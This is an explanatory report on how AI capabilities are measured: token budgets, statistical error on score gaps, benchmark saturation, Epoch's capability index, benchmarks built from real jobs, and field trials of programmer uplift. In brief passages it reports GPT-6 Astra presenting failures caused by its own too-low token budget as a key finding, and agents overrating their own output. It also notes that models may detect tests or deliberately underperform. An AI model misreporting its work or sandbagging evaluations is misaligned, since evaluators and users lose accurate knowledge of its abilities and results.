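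The main objection to Brown's proposal is the cost of high budgets. AISI found in an earlier study of hacking tasks that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. If each doubling adds 3 points, for example, gaining 15 points takes 32 times the budget. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra, one for each combination of harness and reasoning level, cost about $360,000 in total at retail prices. Every run exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's own testing policy. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast-rising computing costs are putting financial pressure on safety researchers, some of whom also get far less time with a model before its release.

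Testing would cost less if score curves soon flattened as models used more tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that each extra token brings a smaller gain and that performance eventually plateaus. That has been true of many models and tasks, but it's risky to assume it of a new model. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr recalls that everyone expected the curves on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to flatten quickly, but they kept rising as more data came in.

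Low token budgets are also useful. METR notes that AISI kept the cap of 2.5 million tokens in one analysis because without it the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate time horizons. A low-budget test can be enough to rank models for everyday work, so it makes sense to reserve very large budgets for testing dangerous abilities, where missing something would do the most harm. Evaluators can easily report the budget beside the score. AISI is also trying to find the smallest budget beyond which a model stops completing new tasks, and to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs.

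### Scaling past the training budget

Even a developer with plenty of money has to decide how much computation to let a model use in a test. James Tillman's essay *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, explains why this has become harder. Developers train reasoning models by letting them work on problems and rewarding success. Suppose a model never used more than 100,000 tokens on a problem during training. With one kind of scaling, extra tokens improve its results only up to about 100,000, and a million would be no better. With the other kind, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation", its results keep improving at a million tokens or even a billion.

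Tillman sets the boundary, N, at the level below which 99% of the training computation falls, so that a single enormous training problem doesn't change how a model is classified. Beyond N, the ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops, and the slope is the actual improvement divided by the improvement the earlier trend predicts. If a model scores 50% at N and 55% at ten times N, where the trend predicts 60%, its slope is 0.5.

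Early reasoning models seem to have been of the first kind. When *e3* (2025) gave several of them 32,000 tokens, about one and a half to two times their training budgets, they gained almost nothing from the extra tokens. Tillman believes that the leading developers began to master the second kind only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. This should be easiest in fields where a model can recognise partial progress, such as mathematics and hacking.

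The evidence for this is still limited because outsiders don't know how much computation developers use per problem in training. We would expect such models to produce rising curves like AISI's, but models simply trained on very long tasks could produce them too.

If Tillman is right, the second kind of model is much harder to test before release. With the first kind, a developer knows N from its own training records and can test up to that point. More tokens won't help, so the result is close to the most the model can do with that method. Tests of the second kind have no natural stopping point. A weak result at 10 million tokens doesn't rule out success at a billion, and the developer may never have seen the model work for that long. In one test that AISI cites, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software, work that would have taken a human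 engineer weeks.

Customers, researchers or criminals may later spend more on one problem than the testers did, and discoveries made after release sometimes come from such large budgets. Prices also fall, so work that only a government could afford at launch may be affordable for a small company a few years later. Models may also detect a test or perform below their ability during it, and then even an enormous budget won't reveal everything they can do. A developer that stops testing while scores are still rising with budget has to leave a safety margin for ability it hasn't seen, and it can't determine the size of that margin from the scores alone.

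## When a small score gap means something

Even if testers give two models the same harness, the same budget and sound tasks, one can score higher by chance. A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its makers could have chosen, and a different selection might have favoured the other model. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. The standard error measures how far a result would typically move for these reasons. As a rule of thumb, the gap between two models has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

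Miller (2024) observes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that AI developers usually put the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. The paper gives the formulas for that test.

### Twenty tasks out of 1,507

CyberGym is a computer-security benchmark with 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, according to *CyberGym* (2025). *How good is Mythos?* reports scores of 83.1% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 1.3-point gap is about 20 tasks.

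If a model either passes or fails each task, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). That is just under 1 point for each model here. The standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 1.4 points, which is larger than the gap itself. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from a 1.4-point lead for GPT-5.5 to a 4-point lead for Mythos Preview.

The two models attempted the same tasks, some of which are easy or hard for both, but this calculation treats the models as if they had taken different tests. A task that both models solve, or both fail, adds nothing to the gap. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task and calculates the standard error from those differences. For tasks scored pass or fail, the standard error is √((d − g²)/n), where d is the share of tasks on which the models disagree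 and g is the gap.

Suppose the two models got different results on 10% of the tasks, or about 150. Mythos Preview would have won about 85 of these and GPT-5.5 about 65. The standard error falls to 0.8 points, but the interval still runs from a 0.3-point lead for GPT-5.5 to a 2.9-point lead for Mythos Preview. If a coin toss had decided each of the 150 tasks, a split at least this uneven would come up about one time in eight.

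The 10% disagreement rate is an assumption, because we can't work out the true rate from the two totals. The unpaired formula in effect assumes 29%, the rate we'd expect if one model's success on a task were unrelated to the other's. If the models disagreed on fewer than about 6.6% of the tasks, the 1.3-point gap would be statistically significant. We therefore need the results for each task to tell whether the two scores reflect a near-tie or a clear lead.

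Under either the 10% or the 29% assumption, it remains unclear which model is better. The models could still differ, since a real lead of almost 3 points would also fit the data.

### Repeated runs, related tasks and chosen benchmarks

A 10% disagreement could be due entirely to luck. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 300 CyberGym tasks and always gets the same result on the rest. Two runs of the model would disagree on about 150 tasks, and their scores would typically differ by a little under a percentage point. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software package for such calculations, states that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

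The formulas above allow for this randomness, as long as each company publishes its only run rather than the best of several. Averaging several runs reduces the randomness. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, averaging two runs cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because extra runs don't change which questions are in the test.

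The formulas do not account for related tasks. CyberGym has an average of eight tasks per project, and a model that copes well with a project's code may solve several for the same reason. At the extreme, if all of a project's tasks had the same result, there would be only 188 independent pieces of evidence, and the paired standard error would rise from 0.8 to about 2.3 points. The real effect varies greatly between benchmarks. When Miller accounted for related questions in Anthropic models' results, the standard error rose by 10% on one reading test and tripled on another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

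Comparing many models or many benchmarks also makes it more likely that some gap will look significant by chance. Suppose a company compares its new model with an equally good rival on 20 unrelated benchmarks. It has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" win for its own model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six openly available models, which make 15 pairs, on 1,497 shared questions. Claims about which model was better held up only after a paired analysis that also corrected for the number of comparisons.

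Readers can't correct for results that a company leaves out. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's score on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition, but not on the harder FrontierMath. OpenAI published a FrontierMath score for GPT-5.5 but not one for the Olympiad. Each company may have had good reasons, but readers couldn't use these results to compare the two models' mathematical ability.

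### Half as many failures

Some small score gaps matter a great deal in practice. A model that improves from 90% to 95% fails half as often, so an employee who repairs its failures has half as many to fix. Each point gained removes a larger share of the failures near the top of the scale, where fewer remain. The CyberGym gap, even if real, means that Mythos Preview fails only about 7% less often than GPT-5.5.

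Failures matter most in long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps, one error ruins it, and errors on different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰), nearly three times the 13% finished by a model that gets each step right 98% of the time.

The result depends heavily on those assumptions. Errors may cluster in certain jobs. If the second model fails at every step of the 2% of jobs that use a file format it can't read, and makes no other errors, its success rate per step is still 98%, but it finishes 98% of its jobs. Errors may also become more common as a job goes on and the model has more to keep track of. A success rate measured on short tasks would then overstate the success rate on long ones.

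Models can also repair their mistakes. If both models notice and fix nine out of ten errors, they finish 90% and 82% of their jobs, so the gap matters much less. But if the weaker one fixes only half of its errors, it finishes 37%. The ability to notice a mistake can matter more than the difference in accuracy. Whether a mistake can be repaired also depends on the work, since a programmer can fix code that fails a test but nobody can take back an email sent to the wrong customer.

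An ordinary benchmark may be too small to detect such a difference. On a test of 500 separate steps, the two models would make about five and ten errors. The difference would be clearest if the stronger model succeeded on every step the weaker one did, plus five more. But if the models were equally good, five differences would all favor the same model about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

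### Benchmarks that no longer separate the leaders

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation on 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R. Their saturation index, e^(−R²), is close to 1 when the top five scores differ by less than the noise. The index was at least 0.7, which they call high, on 29 benchmarks and at least 0.9 on 14. Koyejo co-wrote the study, so it is probably the source of the similar estimate mentioned earlier.

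The count of 29 depends on a very cautious choice. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treated a benchmark with n tasks as if it had only √n. A benchmark of CyberGym's size would count as having 39 tasks. It could be rated "high" for saturation even if its top five models were spread over about 5 points, although the usual formula would easily separate the first from the fifth. When the researchers used the full number of tasks, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, but their order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

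The index also uses the best score so far in place of the highest attainable score. On some of the 29 benchmarks, the leading models may all be stuck at a similar low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. A better model could make such a benchmark useful again.

The study has some lessons for people who build benchmarks, though most are tentative. Saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (55%) than among those under two (43%), but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, partly because extra tasks shrink the standard error in the formula. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age.

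Faulty tasks lower the highest score a model can reach, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, and they can hide large differences between models that score near that limit. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have wrong answer keys and no model can pass them. Two models that score 85% and 88% seem to fail almost equally often, but on the 90 sound tasks one fails five and the other fails two. A benchmark with a modest top score can have this problem too. *How good is Mythos?* mentions a report that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam have answers that conflict with published research.

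When every leading model passes a valid test, AI may have mastered the task it measures. But the models may still differ in ways that the saturated test can't detect. Epoch AI found that nearly saturated benchmarks had helped to hide a real difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around saturation by combining easy and hard benchmarks. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

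1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the available scores, so two models don't have to take exactly the same tests. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes:

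| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range. The formula also shows that equal percentage gains can take very different gains in ECI. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 50 to 52% takes about 0.4 ECI points, but a rise from 95 to 97% takes about 2.5. Near 100%, though, a few lucky answers or faulty questions can produce the same rise, so Epoch AI warns that benchmarks are poor at ranking models that score close to 0 or 100%. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10 and 90%.

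The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 2-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. The uncertainty is often larger than 2 points. In the same data, OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). In November 2026 Epoch AI adopted a new statistical model that, according to its *Our latest work*, has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

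A single number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities, a more basic limitation that those intervals don't cover. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges this but uses a single number anyway, mainly for simplicity, and finds that the results agree with expert assessments. The index works well for tracking progress over several years, but two models with nearly the same ECI can be good at different things.

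### Astra and Fable 5.1

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale. Astra's mathematics index was 170, a record at the time, meaning it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect of a model with a general ECI of 170. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. A company choosing between the two for coding by the general index would have picked the one with the lower software score.

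A 3-point difference in one field is not conclusive, because field-specific indexes rest on fewer benchmarks than the general one. Epoch AI requires only two. But Fable 5.1's lead fits a longer pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Anthropic's models have done better on software than their general ECI would suggest. However, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Astra and Fable 5.1 the same score in a comparison of coding agents. A buyer who trusts that result would choose Astra, which cost about 40% less per task.

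Anyone comparing ECI values should take them all from the same page, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind Astra. Someone who compared that value with Astra's 166 from Lee's page would see a tie, although Astra was ahead on both pages. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two successors to Fable 5.1 and Astra have since taken the top two places.

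The index values also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 152.5 on Anthropic's version of the index and 155.2 on Epoch AI's. *How good is Mythos?* estimated an ECI for Mythos Preview, and leaving out SWE-bench Pro alone lowered the estimate by 0.9 points, nearly half of Astra's lead over Fable 5.1.

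## Tests built from real jobs

An employer can't tell from an ECI of 166 whether a model can price an order for a client or draw a usable floor plan. Some evaluators therefore build tests from paid work and compare the model's output with what a professional would hand in. In February 2026 the best score was 74% on one such test, 30% on another and 4% on a third. The scores differed mostly because the tests' makers chose different jobs and defined success differently.

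### Turning jobs into tasks

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to represent the American economy. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the occupations in each sector with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take an expert seven hours on average. To grade the results, other experts in the same occupation compare unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human and the rest by models, and say which they prefer. Most published results use a subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation.

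*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one of these tasks. An account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer, using a spreadsheet of prices and some World Health Organization standards that the model must find on the web.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses jobs that people had already done for money. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of their 240 projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, at an average of $41 each. Every project consists of the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The average project took 29 hours, though half took less than 11.5. Many produced visual or audio work, such as a 3D model and five animations to advertise a pair of earbuds.

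Three evaluators compare the model's work with the professional's. The project counts as automated if most of them think the model's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving evaluators a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. People from those professions wrote its 480 tasks, which take an expert about two hours on average. The model works in one of 33 simulated workplaces, which contain duplicate files and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. In one task, the model must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under EU law, using folders that also hold another client's papers and other countries' privacy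 laws. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of criteria. The model passes only if the answer meets all of them (*Is Bash All You Need?*, 2026).

*UpBench* (2025) also uses jobs from Upwork's clients. Expert freelancers mark each criterion as passed or failed and explain what was good or bad about the work. The same procedure can grade work that an AI did alone or with a person's help.

| Test | Source of the tasks | Grader | What counts as success |
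|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Written by professionals in 44 occupations | Experts in the occupation | The expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past freelance projects | Three human evaluators | A client would accept the work, and it is as good as the professional's |
| APEX-Agents | Written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | AI judge | The work meets every criterion |
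| UpBench | Client jobs on Upwork | Expert freelancers | Each criterion is passed or failed separately |

### Preferred, correct or accepted

The 74% was the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on GDPval. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the other two, with 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the RLI. Task length can't explain the order of these scores, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but GDPval has by far the highest score.

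GDPval uses the easiest test, which is whether graders prefer the model's work to a human expert's. GPT-5.2 Pro's work won 60% of comparisons and tied another 14%. Two equally good experts would beat each other equally often, so a model that wins 60% and loses 26% is clearly ahead. But being preferred doesn't make the work usable. If the task was to write a quote, the customer might reject both versions or be happy with the one that lost. The results also depend on how ties are counted. GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting won or tied 71% of comparisons, only 3 points below GPT-5.2 Pro, but it won 50% outright, which is 10 points below.

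APEX-Agents is much stricter, because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task. Small error rates add up, as they do over a long job. On tasks with 20 criteria, a model that meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, passes only 36%. Brand and Burnham also report that the makers used language models to make the tasks harder. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean a model can do 30% of a lawyer's work.

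RLI tasks require a complete product that someone would pay for, often in a format that models handle badly. When the RLI launched, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing or malformed parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18% (some had several faults). One video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When the RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six of the projects, or 2.5%. These were cheaper than average, with a combined price of $1,720, or about 1.2% of the $143,991 that all the projects had cost.

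The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had the best rate by July 2026, at 15.8%, or 38 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best available model may do better.

Some of the increase probably came from a better harness. Brand and Burnham report that the first evaluations gave models one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the 2026 tests they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A separate "critic" agent also inspected each result and sent it back for improvement, because the working agents tended to overrate their own output. The Center for AI Safety doesn't say how any of the original models would have done under these conditions, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from better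 models and how much from the harness.

The comparison among the three new models is more reliable. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. However, it had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because its tokens cost more. The five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

The RLI also casts doubt on time horizons as a general measure of progress, because they depend on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI. That holds for coding, but on the RLI, models' success didn't fall as human working time rose. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

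### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

GDPval and the RLI are meant to represent a large part of the economy. Epoch AI ran a much smaller test of whether AI could do the jobs of its own staff. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over several tasks, counting one as done only if the result was good enough to use. The AI failed at all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an agent that moved part of an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site but made a mess of the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of doing that whole task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

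The Epoch Automation Reports extend this experiment. Mantell and Stewart describe how six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. The evaluators scored the results against a rubric, a list of what they would expect from a human employee's work.

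*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average rubric score of 65%. Epoch AI would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

Work that earns 65% of a rubric's points can be worth much less than 65% of the job, partly because some items are easier than others. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. A single mistake can also ruin otherwise good work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Clear writing and tidy code would still earn points on a rubric, even though the finding was false.

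Other faults were matters of taste and judgement. Given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a chart crowded with information, while the human designer's was clean and simple. In general, the models did better on coding and data analysis than on work with no set standard for a good result.

In November, Epoch AI tested six models again, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI. Hong reported that none met the standard for an employee. They may still have come closer than their predecessors, but a pass-or-fail verdict wouldn't show that.

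### What changes when work becomes acceptable

Unacceptable work can still save time. Suppose a report takes an employee 10 hours to write. An AI draft takes 2 hours to check and, if it is faulty, another 5 hours to fix:

| Acceptable drafts | Does the employee check them? | Employee's time per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 7 hours |
| Half | Yes | 4.5 hours |
| Nine in ten | Yes | 2.5 hours |
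| Nearly all | No | Close to zero |

The saving grows steadily as the drafts improve, then jumps again once they are reliable enough that nobody has to check them. The company can then produce as many reports as it wants without finding more people to check them. How reliable the drafts need to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A company might stop checking internal charts long before it stops checking contracts.

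The jump in value from a partly right design to a finished one is larger for a customer who can't do the repairs. A designer can fix the prongs on an AI-made model of an engagement ring, but to the jeweller who commissioned it, a model that is 65% right may be worth nothing and a finished one may be worth the full price.

Failed attempts also cost money. Only 15.8% of Fable 5's attempts at RLI projects succeed, so if it spent its whole $150 budget on every project, each success would cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. Most runs probably cost less than the limit, but someone also has to check the results to find the good ones.

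One of Epoch AI's tasks has already crossed the threshold. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its own work. Hong and colleagues suggest that this threshold may explain why AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores. If so, the impact should grow much larger as more tasks cross it.

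This explanation is plausible, but 11 tasks from one research group aren't enough to establish it. Companies may also be slow to adopt tools that already work. Even if each task crosses its threshold suddenly, thousands of tasks crossing at different times could produce a fairly smooth rise across the economy.

### Do these tests rank models differently?

Tests built from real jobs mostly show the same large differences between models as ordinary benchmarks do. Newer models generally do better on the RLI than older ones. In Epoch AI's test, the models with downloadable weights did worse than the leading closed models and struggled even with well-defined tasks. They also trail on ordinary benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart put the best of them six to seven months behind the leaders on a cybersecurity version of the ECI.

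When models have similar scores, their order often changes from one test to another. GPT-6 Astra had a small lead over Fable 5.1 on the ECI, but the two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's own work. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash led APEX-Agents with 24.0%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google sells as the more capable model. On the RLI at launch, all six agents completed between two and six projects, so their order meant very little. Mazeika and colleagues had to add direct comparisons between pairs of models to detect differences in quality among work that nobody would have accepted.

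Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between models. In the first GDPval results in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, equalling or beating the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Its advantage was largely in layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Firms could reasonably choose different models from the same results, depending on whether they need attractive slides or correct accounts.

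But formatting problems can also result from the test conditions. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that, among other instructions, told the model to render its files as images and check them. With this prompt, the squares disappeared and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

These tests therefore add little to an ordinary benchmark when we only want to rank two nearly equal models. They are more useful for showing how far the best model is from doing a particular job and what it gets wrong.

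### The graders

Judging professional work well takes a lot of expert time. For GDPval, each comparison took an expert over an hour. With three attempts at each of the 220 tasks and three graders for each attempt, one model needs 1,980 judgements. If graders made each one separately, that would take about 2,000 hours, or a working year for one person. RLI evaluators are much faster, averaging 11 minutes per project. That seems short for work that took a professional 29 hours, though evaluators can reject a badly broken file quickly.

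Experts also disagree with each other. On GDPval, two human graders agreed 71% of the time. The RLI's figure is 94.4%, but it comes from a period when almost every project failed. Two graders who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues themselves expect agreement to fall as the work gets more complex.

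Graders may also recognise whose work they are judging. In GDPval, Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, and OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes.

An AI judge would be cheaper, but the Center for AI Safety found that its own judge was far too generous. It had tuned the judge on older models, so that the judge accepted about as many of their projects as human evaluators did (3.3%). On newer models the judge accepted far too many:

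| Model | Automation rate, human evaluators | Automation rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order. It was weak at opening and using the professional software. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge that looks only at the picture will miss the flaws in the 3D model. Using an AI judge is less of a problem for APEX-Agents, where most answers are text and the criteria are factual.

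### Which jobs, and how much of each

Brand and Burnham mainly criticize the tasks for being too self-contained. In GDPval, the RLI and APEX-Agents, the model gets one set of instructions and delivers one result. It can't ask the client what they meant or show them a draft. GDPval and the RLI also supply only the necessary material, which is reasonable for a freelance job but unlike most office work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they gave models less context.

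So even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could replace the people who do these jobs. Brand and Burnham expect AI to change the work as coding agents changed programming, with people spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking. Epoch AI's own test is more realistic in that the models had to find their way around a workspace, but they still couldn't discuss the task with a colleague.

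The RLI left out work that requires talking to a client or working on a team, along with back-end programming and anything that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The public part of GDPval has only five tasks per occupation, far too few to tell whether a model is good at, for example, property management.

Researchers also disagree about which jobs a test should sample. GDPval's approach suits someone who wants to know how much of the economy AI might affect. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake for tracking the best models, because many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative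 trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly in software engineering.

*JobBench* samples the tasks that workers would like to hand over to AI. These tasks could be very different from those in GDPval or GDPx, since the most tedious part of a job isn't necessarily the most valuable. A hospital that wants to relieve its nurses of paperwork would learn more from this kind of test than from one weighted by wages, while an investor might prefer the wage-weighted test.

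## Field trials of people using AI

In most tests built from real jobs, the model works alone, but many people use AI as a helper. For example, a programmer asks it for a draft and corrects it, or a patient asks it whether to see a doctor. Uplift is how much better people perform with a model than without it. It can be much smaller than you would expect from the model's own score if people don't know what to ask or which answers to trust.

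To measure uplift, researchers need to know how people would have done without the model, and they can't learn that from ordinary usage data. Suppose a company's keen programmers finish 12 tasks a week and its other programmers finish 8, with or without AI. If only the keen ones adopt AI, its users will finish 50% more tasks than everyone else, although AI has made no difference. Keenness is a confounder here, something other than the model's capability that could produce the same result. In a randomised trial, researchers deal with confounders by choosing at random who gets the model. If the trial is large enough, both groups will have about the same share of keen programmers and will also be similar in ways nobody thought to measure.

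The result also depends on what the control group can use instead of the model. In the medical and biology trials below, the control group could search the internet, so those trials measured how much a model helps beyond internet search. Even a model with extensive knowledge may add little if people can find the same information themselves.

### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

METR's best-known trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 programmers had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers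 mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

METR measured the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The estimate was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own estimates. The 19% figure corrects for that.

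The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would take an hour without AI actually took about 71 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken 48. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

Programmers with access to the AI were free not to use it. If they had known in advance when it would help, they would have lost little or no time, so the slowdown partly reflects poor judgement about when to use it. Screen recordings showed programmers spending less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Reviewers in METR's maintainer study, described earlier, also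 found faults in AI code that had passed its tests.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large and complex code. The AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors had. Unfamiliarity with Cursor is a less convincing explanation, because programmers who had used it before slowed down about as much as the others. The study's 16 programmers are too few to separate these causes with any confidence. The setting was unusually hard for AI, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

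Even in a randomised trial, the result can depend on which outcome is measured. Earlier field studies had found that AI increased programmers' output by 14 to 51%, measured in counts such as lines of code or submitted changes. In METR's trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so counting lines would have shown a large gain even though AI slowed them down.

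### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. By February 2026 it had decided that the data were unreliable and that it needed a new design, as METR (2026) explained when it published these estimates:

| Group | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
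| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. More programmers refused to take part this time because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One of them avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

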